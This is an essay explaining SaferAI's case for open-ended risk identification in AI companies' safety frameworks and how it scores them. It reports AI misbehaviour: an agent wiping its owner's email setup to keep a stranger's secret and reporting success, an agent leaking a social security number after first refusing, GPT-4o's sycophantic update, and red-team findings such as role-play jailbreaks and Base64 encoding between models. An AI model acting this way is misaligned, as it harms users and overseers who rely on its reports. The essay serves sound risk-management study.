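# SaferAI's case for open-ended risk identification in frontier AI safety frameworks

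## SaferAI and the safety frameworks it assesses

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage the risks of their technology. It has rated those companies since 2024 and now bases its ratings on their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. One of its main criticisms is that companies watch a short list of risks fixed in advance. It wants them to also commit to searching for risks that nobody has listed.

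### What a safety framework contains

Companies give their safety frameworks different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's detailed assessment, defines a safety framework as a corporate policy that outlines a company's risk management practices and justifies how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Unlike a model card, which documents a single model, a framework is a standing commitment.

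These frameworks usually follow an "if-then" logic. For example, a company may decide that a model needs more than ordinary protection if it can talk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The company's framework names that capability and commits the company to test for it. If a model has the capability, the company must put the safeguards stated in the framework in place, such as filters on biological questions and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere). If the company cannot provide these safeguards, it does not proceed with the model.

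METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared several of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share a basic structure, pairing capability thresholds with security for the weights and measures against misuse, and setting conditions for halting development and deployment when the measures fall short.

### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks early. The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit, where on 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had accepted voluntary commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

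The commitments also outline what the framework should do. A company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explains how it chose them, and describes how it will keep risks below them. "In the extreme", signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep risks below the thresholds. The best practices they endorse include red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour, to find "severe and novel threats". The commitments therefore included looking for new threats from the start, but they contain no method for finding them.

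SaferAI later rated the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and NVIDIA were not among the original sixteen signatories, but the UK government's page on the commitments (2024) records that further organisations had been added by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had promised to publish a framework but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, also gives a count of twelve and adds that implementation "can be mixed".

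Companies often revise their safety frameworks, so any rating can become outdated. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by 3 June 2026, its cutoff for evidence. SaferAI's scores for these companies may therefore describe text that is no longer in force.

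### SaferAI as an organisation

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which started work in 2023 and has its registered address in Paris. Campos had earlier co-founded EffiSciences, a French organisation that trains people in responsible AI. The Singapore Conference on AI still listed Campos as chief executive in April 2025 (SCAI, *Siméon Campos*, 2025). The OECD's more recent profile, *Siméon Campos*, lists Campos as founder and board member. Luma's event page *Inside SaferAI* names Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote much of the research discussed here, as executive director.

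SaferAI's stated aim is to "incentivize the development and deployment of safer AI systems through better risk management". It pursues this partly by rating companies. It also works on technical standards and took part in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to its grant page on Manifund, a site where grantmakers publish their decisions and reasons.

SaferAI's funding is only partly public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $311,000 in general support for SaferAI from the donor Jaan Tallinn, of which $111,000 is a pledge to match gifts from others. On Manifund, the grantmaker Adam Gleave gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000. He called it a "reputable and informed source" on AI risk management but warned that fast growth under inexperienced leadership would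 strain the organisation. According to SaferAI's Manifund page, it has several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field but cannot publicly disclose a detailed list.

SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Campos told TIME that the purpose was to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk (Chow, 2024). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) followed in February 2025 and gave the full theory behind the ratings. It proposes a complete risk management process for AI developers, and the word "framework" in its title refers to this proposed method, not to a company's policy. SaferAI turned the proposal into 65 criteria and published a second edition of the ratings on 17 July 2025, which Semafor covered the next day (*AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Stelling and colleagues then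 wrote up the assessment as a paper, which they revised in March 2026.

SaferAI's more recent work has moved towards studying open research questions and examining particular models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), published in February, has 29 authors, including SaferAI staff. On 16 July 2026 SaferAI published lessons from an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system poses acceptable risk. On 2 August it published a risk evaluation of the AI model GLM-5.2. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which SaferAI released on 17 September, draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

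SaferAI grades the twelve companies against a standard it wrote, and it helped one of them, G42, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose the G42 work and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it. The scores will still be of limited use to a reader who rejects the standard.

### Risk management in other industries

That standard comes from industries outside AI, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have practised formal risk management for decades. According to Campos and colleagues, Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of existing approaches found that most industries share five steps. SaferAI reorganises these into four components.

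| Step common to most industries | What the organisation does | Where SaferAI puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets the context, resources, acceptable risk levels and responsibilities | Acceptable levels go under analysis and evaluation; responsibilities go under governance |
| Identification | Finds potential risks and their sources, and models them | Identification |
| Analysis | Estimates how likely and how harmful each risk is, and sets priorities | Analysis and evaluation |
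| Treatment | Chooses countermeasures and carries them out | Treatment |
| Control and monitoring | Tracks how the risks change and whether the countermeasures work | Treatment |

SaferAI splits up the planning step. Campos and colleagues have companies set acceptable risk levels after identifying risks, because the right unit can depend on the risk, such as money lost for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons. A company has to know which risks it faces before it can choose a unit. They follow the AI guidance of the US standards agency NIST in making governance a separate component, arguing that AI has little regulation and its risk management is young. They group monitoring with treatment because a safeguard that worked at launch may stop working later.

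A *risk domain* is a broad category of harm that a company tracks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists three that OpenAI tracks: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement.

A *risk model* is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's capabilities or tendencies could lead to a specific harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a risk model might describe a language model helping a criminal group find a flaw in widely used software, which the group then uses to plant malware in a large company, causing the company to lose money. Breaking the path into steps lets experts estimate each one. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on which hacking tasks an AI model would have to manage before it raised such a group's chance of success by ten percentage points. Those tasks can then serve as a test whose results correspond to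 a specific increase in risk, unlike the results of most AI benchmarks.

The *risk tolerance* is the maximum level of risk that a company says it will accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a far stricter and more exact limit for aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process, and that companies should state their own until then.

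A company that sets a risk tolerance can justify its if-then commitments. Suppose the tolerance is a 10% annual chance of some harm, and releasing a model without safeguards would raise the chance to 40%. The safeguards must then remove at least three quarters of the risk. For a more capable model that would raise the chance to 80%, they must remove at least seven eighths. The tolerance and the model's capability level together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards. Without a tolerance, an outsider can see that a company has matched a safeguard to a capability but can't judge whether the safeguard is strong enough.

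### What SaferAI finds missing

SaferAI's general complaint, made by Campos and colleagues, is that the first company frameworks generally neither build on the risk management literature nor refer to it, and that they depart from its norms "without clear justification".

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says that many developers already have broad risk management policies, and that companies created frontier frameworks for risks that conventional approaches may not handle adequately. This argument has some merit. Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, and nobody can plan to learn from an engineered pandemic in the same way. SaferAI accepts the premise. Stelling and colleagues list irreversible harm and unpredictable jumps in capability as features that set AI apart, and conclude that AI companies need to be more proactive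 than older industries. But the Forum's argument is a much stronger reason to add to conventional risk management than to leave out basic parts of it.

Campos and colleagues identify three such omissions. The first is a defined risk tolerance. A company that never states its risk tolerance still implies one through the safeguards it accepts as sufficient, but outsiders cannot tell what it is, and the accepted risk can gradually rise as models improve.

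Companies also did not estimate the probability and severity of harms, either quantitatively, as numbers, or even semi-quantitatively, as ranked bands. SaferAI is asking for something the field has not fully worked out. More than a year and a half after the original complaint, Jackson and colleagues still describe an "absence of rigorous quantitative methods" and treat the proper form of a risk model as an open question. A company could fairly answer that precise figures would be premature, but that objection is weaker against rough bands.

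The remaining omission is a systematic procedure for identifying risks, although most companies can name the domains they track. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in late 2025 covers automated AI research and three areas of misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company says it chose these domains based on "early research" into where severe harm was most likely, but the reviewers found no formal method behind the choice.

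SaferAI thinks a company should identify risks by classifying those already known from the literature, searching for unknown ones, and modeling how each could lead to harm. The company then designs thresholds, tests and safeguards for the risks it has identified. The dispute over open-ended risk identification concerns the search for unknown risks.

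## What open-ended risk identification requires, and the argument for it

Campos and colleagues ask a company to start by working through the risks already described in the literature and in catalogues such as the AI Risk Repository. The company may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must document the reason. This rule is demanding, since a company can't drop a risk just because the research on it is thin.

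In what Campos and colleagues call open-ended red teaming, experts probe a model for unforeseen risks without limiting the search to categories chosen beforehand. Most red teaming is narrower. For example, a tester who tries to get bomb-making instructions past a filter is checking a safeguard against a known risk, however inventive the attempts are.

The company then models how each risk, known or new, could lead to harm. It focuses on the most severe and most probable scenarios, and records its methods, the experts it consulted and the scenarios they identified. A discovery in testing has little effect on thresholds or safeguards until the company adds it to a risk model.

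Campos and colleagues place most of this work before the final training run, partly to protect it from the pressure of release deadlines. Open-ended red teaming has to wait until there is a model to test, so the search for unknown risks is the part of risk identification most exposed to that pressure.

### New domains and new routes to harm

An unknown risk can be a whole domain that the company does not track, or a new route to harm within a domain that it does. Campos and colleagues give an example of a new route. A company modeling the risk of biological weapons might assume that an AI model is dangerous only if it learned dangerous biology during training. But if the model has a long enough context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), a user can supply the knowledge instead by giving it many papers to read.

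Suppose a company had removed such papers from the training data and then used exam questions to confirm that the model knew little about pathogens. Both the safeguard and the test would miss the new route. The company's list of domains would still be correct, since it already included biological weapons, but the company would need to update its risk model and add the papers to its test.

### How the search works

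Campos and colleagues want both company staff and outside organisations to test the model. The testers need relevant expertise, enough time and resources, adequate access to the model, and a method for exploring it systematically. The company must also commit not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings.

The right kind of access depends on what the testers are looking for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. An early version without safeguards suits open-ended discovery, but it is harder to use and behaves differently from the eventual product. Testing the released product shows what users will encounter, but by then they are already exposed to any risks the testers find. A thorough search would test the model at several stages of development. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives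 testers open-ended instructions and lets them choose how to test the model.

Testers can report more vulnerabilities than anyone has time to study in depth, so Campos and colleagues suggest triage in several stages, with fuller review and risk modelling as a vulnerability proves significant. Early on, the company can use a fishbone diagram, which puts the problem at the head of a spine and groups possible causes along the ribs. For a voice assistant that starts imitating its user, the ribs might be the training data, the user's own audio and the output filter. If the risk is new and severe, the company analyses it further and revises its risk models, thresholds and safeguards as needed. Campos and colleagues don't specify when a finding counts as significant, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

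Nuclear power and aviation have more formal techniques. Engineers draw an event tree forwards from something that goes wrong, such as a burst pipe, and split it at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. They draw a fault tree backwards, from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Using the two together, they can find routes to harm that nobody had considered and estimate a probability for each branch. But somebody has to name the initial failure or the disaster first, so the trees are much better for finding new routes within a known domain than for finding new domains.

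Penetration testing is closer to open-ended red teaming. Security specialists attack a computer system to find its weaknesses before criminals do, starting with the working system and following up on whatever they find.

### Open-ended searches in practice

In an early Anthropic exercise with very loose instructions, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers saw a few example topics but chose their own, and they produced 38,961 attacks. They picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn and rated the attack's success at the end. Reviewers later sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks using 20 topic labels. "Other" was among the common labels, which suggests that the workers had gone beyond the categories the researchers had in mind.

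Campos and colleagues recommend building on OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, a later and more structured exercise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked in four phases from March to June 2024. The first ten tested an early version that handled only single exchanges in audio and text. Later groups worked with images, longer conversations and better safeguards, and the last group of 65 used the real phone app.

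During testing, GPT-4o would, on rare occasions, reply in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI already knew that fraudsters might ask a model to imitate someone, but unprompted imitation was a new way for harm to arise in a known risk domain. OpenAI built a classifier that compares the output with the approved voices and blocks it if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

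A more recent search tested AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents access to email, chat and a command line, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them in any way they liked. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, then disclosed it when the researcher asked for the full email.

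Another agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. That person then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested wiping its whole local email setup, did so once the person approved, and reported success. The owner could no longer use the agent's email, and the message was still in the online mailbox. A checklist for agents would probably include leaks of private data, but it is much less likely to include an agent disabling its owner's email to protect someone else's secret. These agents were early prototypes with few restrictions, and the study was not designed to estimate how often such failures happen.

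### Whether broad categories are enough

SaferAI's argument for a standing commitment to open-ended searches for risks, put together from its two main papers, has four steps. First, new capabilities bring hazards that no existing list anticipates. Second, some hazards could do harm too severe to learn from afterwards. Third, a dedicated search finds at least some of these hazards in time. Fourth, the company changes what it does in response to the findings.

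A company could answer that it doesn't need to anticipate every hazard, because broad categories will cover the ones it misses. "Biological weapons" covers the long-context route just as it covers any other, and the failures described above mostly fall under old headings such as privacy and impersonation.

A category heading doesn't specify what to test. In the context-window example, the company used the wrong test for a correctly identified category. A company could avoid this problem by testing outcomes: let novices use the model with any documents and tools they like, and see how far they get with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Such a trial can catch routes that nobody listed, and it is probably the best alternative to open-ended red teaming within a known domain. But someone still has to design a trial for each domain, and Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating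 misuse as immature, particularly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding software. Outcome tests also can't reveal a domain that the company has missed.

The examples support this step of the argument better for new routes than for new domains, because none of the three exercises identified a previously unknown category of catastrophe.

### Cohere's case against speculative risks

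One could agree with Stelling and colleagues that some AI harms would be irreversible and still object that safety staff have limited time, and that spending it on imagined disasters leaves less for harms people face now.

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, comes closest to this position. When Cohere (2025) announced its framework in February 2025, it described itself as "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems of businesses and governments. In *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) sets aside risks from radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Its stated reason is the quality of the evidence more than the effort involved. It considers the research on these risks immature and says that studies often lack a clear account of how harm would occur. For example, it says existing work on biological risk looks at access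 to information but not at the other steps that lead to harm, and doesn't systematically compare language models with the internet.

The complaint about incomplete chains is fair, and SaferAI's risk models are meant to fill that gap. But weak research leaves a harm's likelihood unknown, not low, so it would not justify an exclusion under the rule Campos and colleagues propose. Cohere confuses the amount of research on a harm with the harm's likelihood. In its table of harms, it rates discriminatory summaries of job applicants' CVs as highly likely because "there is a large body of research" on the problem, and by that standard a risk that nobody has studied could never rank high.

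Open-ended red teaming is also less speculative than it sounds, because testers run an existing model and record what happens. This can make an unknown risk "observable today", in Cohere's phrase. Cohere already does multidisciplinary red teaming based on realistic uses, and lists unexpected patterns of use after deployment among its key risks. Cohere's argument is stronger against elaborate modelling of distant scenarios than against an open-ended search for risks.

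Ahmad and colleagues warn, however, that their kind of red teaming may take too much time and money for smaller organisations to do at scale. Most of the crowdworkers in Anthropic's exercise earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and at that rate, pay for the whole set of attacks would come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000. Experts in virology or computer security cost far more. A company with less capable models could reasonably run a smaller search or rely on what others have found, but it should not skip the search.

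### What testers can and can't find

The harder objection is that even an open-ended search finds only what testers can imagine. Ganguli and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs, even though their models' training data included Python code. Anthropic staff had also found that they could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the published data contained no such attack. Collecting many attacks didn't guarantee variety either. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to complete more paid tasks.

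A company can recruit more varied testers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, with experts in fields ranging from chemistry to child safety. This helps, but choosing experts by field still means starting from a list of areas to test. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's internal teams generally choose the initial areas, which outside experts then refine or broaden.

Automated search is another option. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a system that looks for situations in which AI agents cause unintended or harmful outcomes. Across four agents, it found 192 such situations, while two other automated methods, STAC and TRACE, found 105 and 27 respectively. It also tried about three times as many different tools as STAC and nearly twice as many as TRACE. Such software can try combinations that a person would not think of, but a human or automated judge must still recognise an outcome as harmful.

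The best reply to the objection is that testers can run into a hazard without having imagined it. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent wiped its email setup after a researcher asked it to keep a secret and kept pushing. Nobody needed to predict that it would. Testers do need to recognize when something has gone wrong, and Ahmad and colleagues expect this to get harder, since judging the output of a more capable model takes more expertise. A subtle flaw in advanced biological advice is harder to spot than a wiped email setup.

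### Whether findings change decisions

OpenAI has acted on several discoveries. Besides the voice classifier, Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used the testers' prompts and variations written by GPT-4 to build automated tests for some of these areas. When testers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI investigated whether one model could encode a message for another to decode. In these examples the company added a safeguard or a test, which doesn't show that a finding would lead it to give up a release it wanted.

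A search that finds nothing poses a different problem, because nobody can show that a search is complete. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". Shapira and colleagues point out that a single counterexample proves a vulnerability, whereas showing that a system is robust takes extensive evidence. A company could therefore run a weak search, find little and present the result as reassuring. A team that had used only STAC could not have known that another method could find nearly twice as many harmful situations.

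Open-ended testing can miss risks, so a company has strong reason not to treat a clean result as permission to release a model. The testing is still worth doing, because its findings are useful even if other problems remain. The company should record who tested the model, what access they had, how long they spent, and whether they were still finding new problems at the end. If they were, the company stopped too early, but even if they weren't, a different method might find more.

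### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gives an unusually frank account of how the company missed the problem. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

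OpenAI's automated evaluations found no problems, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the evaluations OpenAI ran before deployment tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users, and the users in this case were not malicious. Some of the experts who informally try out each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the positive results and launched the new version.

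This is only partly an example of an unknown risk. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, was researching related problems, and discouraged the behaviour in its published guidelines for models. A better classification of known risks, with a test for each, might well have caught it. But some of the contributing factors were new. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. People had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so flattery could do more damage.

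The case also doesn't support the claim that some harms are too severe to learn from. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, noticed the problem within days and withdrew the update. Some users may have been hurt in the meantime, but the company could undo the change and learn from it. It could not have done so if anyone could download the model's weights, or if the harm had become irreversible within those few days.

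The case suggests that people testing without a checklist can notice problems that planned evaluations miss. It also shows that this achieves little if the company isn't prepared to act on what they find. In a blog post the same day, the programmer Simon Willison said he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user trials outweigh the informal testers' judgment (Willison, 2025). OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches based on qualitative signals, even when the user trials look good.

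That seems obviously right in hindsight, but "slightly off" is a vague warning, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. With the kind of triage Campos and colleagues propose, the company could have held the update for a few days to find out what the testers were reacting to, rather than either launching or cancelling it.

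## How SaferAI scores the frameworks, and what it found

When SaferAI rates a company's safety framework, it checks whether the framework commits the company to searching for unknown risks. A company that runs such searches without committing to them gets no credit, though SaferAI has not always applied this rule.

### From published research to written commitments

In the first edition, in October 2024, SaferAI gave six companies grades out of five based on everything they had made public, including research papers and the documents that accompany new models. Chow reported that the researchers assessed how companies red-teamed their models and their plans for modelling threats and reducing risk. xAI came last with a zero. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, SaferAI's post about the system, concluded that every company was far from scoring above 4, the threshold for strong risk management.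 Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments did their own assessments.

In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentage scores and began assessing only the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. Counting other publications had also favoured large companies, which publish much more.

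In 2024 a company could earn credit for open-ended red teaming it had carried out and written up, but since the change in 2025 it has had to promise to do it. The change also removed Mistral AI, which SaferAI had graded in the first edition but which had not published a framework, so a company can now avoid a low score by not publishing one.

The July edition ranked Anthropic first with 35% and estimated that a company adopting every best practice in the industry would score 53%, according to the ratings page quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* The paper followed in December 2025, and its March 2026 revision gives the two figures as 34% and 54%. SaferAI rescored xAI and Google DeepMind when they changed their frameworks during the assessment, but version 3 of Anthropic's policy came too late to be included. The 2024 grades are not meaningfully comparable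 with the later percentages, since both the documents and the scale changed. SaferAI intends to keep the newer method fixed so that future editions can show progress.

### How a framework gets its score

SaferAI's 65 criteria fall under the four components of its risk management method: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Each component counts for a quarter of the total. Within a component, SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are.

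Each criterion has a short checklist, and graders choose one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A mark of 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 50% means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than distinguishing between two middling efforts.

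SaferAI scores "we will" higher than "we may consider", because a company that says only that it may do something can do nothing without breaking its word. On some criteria, a company can make up for a vague promise by letting outside auditors verify what it does.

SaferAI's score for risk identification gives 40% of the weight to classifying known risks, 20% to searching for unknown risks, and 40% to risk modelling. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on these, for a total of about 32% (0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18). That is the highest risk identification score of any company, despite the 0% for unknown risks.

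One researcher scored the first three components and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This is a reasonable check for consistency, but reviewers who see a score first may be drawn towards it. The authors don't report how often the reviewers wanted to change a score. The published reasoning and suggested improvements run to over 100,000 words.

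### What SaferAI requires on unknown risks

Criterion 1.2 covers the search for unknown risks. The company's own search counts for 70% of the criterion's score and a search by third parties for 30%.

To get full marks for its own search, a company must commit to a process dedicated to finding unknown risks and run it before deploying a frontier model. The process can look for new risk domains or new routes to harm. The framework must specify what resources, time and access the team doing the search gets, and explain why they are adequate. It must also describe the expertise the work requires and give reasons to think the team has it. The checklist for third parties is nearly identical.

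Two smaller criteria relate to the same principle. One covers monitoring for new risks after deployment, and the other covers whether the company updates its risk models in response to red-team findings. With the weights multiplied together, the table shows how many points a company would gain by going from zero to the best score any company achieved.

| What SaferAI looks for | Weight within the total | Share of total | Best score | Points from matching it |
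|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unknown risks before deployment | 25% × 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Monitoring for new risks after deployment | 25% × 50% × 10% | 1.25% | 75% | 0.9 |
| Using red-team findings to update risk models | 25% × 40% × 40% × 15% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.1 |
| All three | | 6.85% | | 1.5 |

A framework could therefore ignore the principle entirely and still score 93%. SaferAI counts the principle among the foundations of risk management, but 65 criteria share the total, so the average criterion is worth only about 1.5%. A company's own search is worth 3.5%, and the search criterion as a whole carries as much weight as all the oversight of the company by its board and other governing bodies.

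The 0.6% weight for updating risk models is harder to defend, because a company gains very little from a good search for risks if it doesn't use the results. SaferAI also gives less than 0.2% to a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, although its own method requires one. All twelve companies scored zero on that promise.

### Amazon's 10%

Amazon scored highest on the search for unknown risks, at 10%. It received this score for a short passage in its framework about its network of internal and external red teamers, whom it calls "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities".

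SaferAI's graders thought this passage showed some awareness that experts who work with a model can discover things nobody expected. They also noted that Amazon doesn't commit to a process for finding new risk domains or new routes to harm, and doesn't describe the method or the team's expertise in any detail. They gave Amazon 10% on each half of the criterion because the passage mentions both internal and external testers. This adds half a percentage point to Amazon's overall score, which is 18%.

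A stricter grader could have given zero, because Amazon's framework uses "critical capability" for abilities in three domains it has already chosen: weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. On that reading, the red teamers watch for dangers that Amazon already expects.

There is also a case for giving Amazon a higher mark on the search for unknown risks. Elsewhere in its framework, Amazon promises to work with governments, experts and other companies so that its thresholds account for "evolving (and potentially new) threats". SaferAI counted that sentence towards outside validation of risk models, where Amazon received 25%, and not towards the search. Raising the search mark to 25% would add only three quarters of a point to Amazon's total, so a dispute over a single mark like this one matters more for judging what a company has promised than for its rank.

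### The results

The scores below cover OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's of May 2025, xAI's of August 2025 and version 3 of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025. Several companies have since replaced theirs. The overall and risk identification scores come from the paper's main text, and the other two columns come from its appendix.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Search for unknown risks | Monitoring for new risks after deployment |
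|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
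| Median | 18% | 16% | 0% | 10% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on the search for unknown risks. G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". Each scored 10% for its own search and 0% for third-party search, giving a weighted total of 7%.

Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the "frontier five" because their models were the most capable at the time. All five scored zero, which matters more than the zeros for Naver or Magic because these five are the most likely to meet a new kind of hazard first. Meta's monitoring after deployment is the only substantial commitment in this area.

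The companies did only slightly better on known risks. Nine of them track between two and four risk domains, and most don't explain why they left others out. Only Google DeepMind covered all four domains that SaferAI considers standard for chatbots: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and automated AI research. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. xAI set out five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. SaferAI considers this the only risk model published in any of the frameworks. No company published estimates of how likely and how severe its scenarios were.

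The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the highest score among rated companies on each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, and SaferAI uses it to argue that much better frameworks are feasible today. A company can't easily dismiss a commitment as impractical when another company has already made it.

That argument doesn't work for unknown risks, where the highest score is 10%. Amazon already has that score and would gain nothing by copying its peers, while the nine companies that scored zero would each gain half a point. SaferAI needs other evidence of feasibility, such as the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI have run, or an earlier OpenAI framework that promised to look for new categories of risk.

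### Inconsistent figures

Some of the paper's figures conflict. In the discussion, eight companies score zero on the search for unknown risks and the rest score 10%. The appendix, which scores the criterion's two halves separately, is more reliable and shows nine zeros, two scores of 7% and one of 10%. The overall scores of Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are each one point higher in the appendix than in the main text. The paper also gives Meta 75% for monitoring after deployment, but the marks in the main text produce a score of about 63%.

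The paper gives the peer ceiling, the score from combining the best marks on each criterion, as 54% in the abstract, 51% in the main text and 52% in the appendix. The abstract's figure fits the definition best. For risk analysis and evaluation, combining the best marks gives 39%, but the main text lists 28%, which is the score of OpenAI, the highest-scoring company in that area.

Most of these slips change little, and none affects the finding that companies promise almost nothing on unknown risks. But they are a reason to be cautious about individual scores and small differences between scores. G42's score for internal audit, for example, is 10%, 25% or 50% depending on where one looks.

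### What a zero means

The ratings measure what companies promise, which can differ a lot from what they do. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for its 2022 red-teaming exercise because it doesn't appear in the company's current framework, and they couldn't tell whether it was a lasting practice or a discontinued experiment. OpenAI's zero likewise doesn't reflect its external testing of GPT-4o.

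A framework's score can also overstate what the company does in practice. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI acknowledges that ratings may even encourage companies to make promises mainly to look good.

SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices a company should document publicly. It accepts that a detailed promise can expose a company to legal liability, but considers this part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. A low score therefore means that the risk management described in the framework is probably inadequate, whatever the company does in private.

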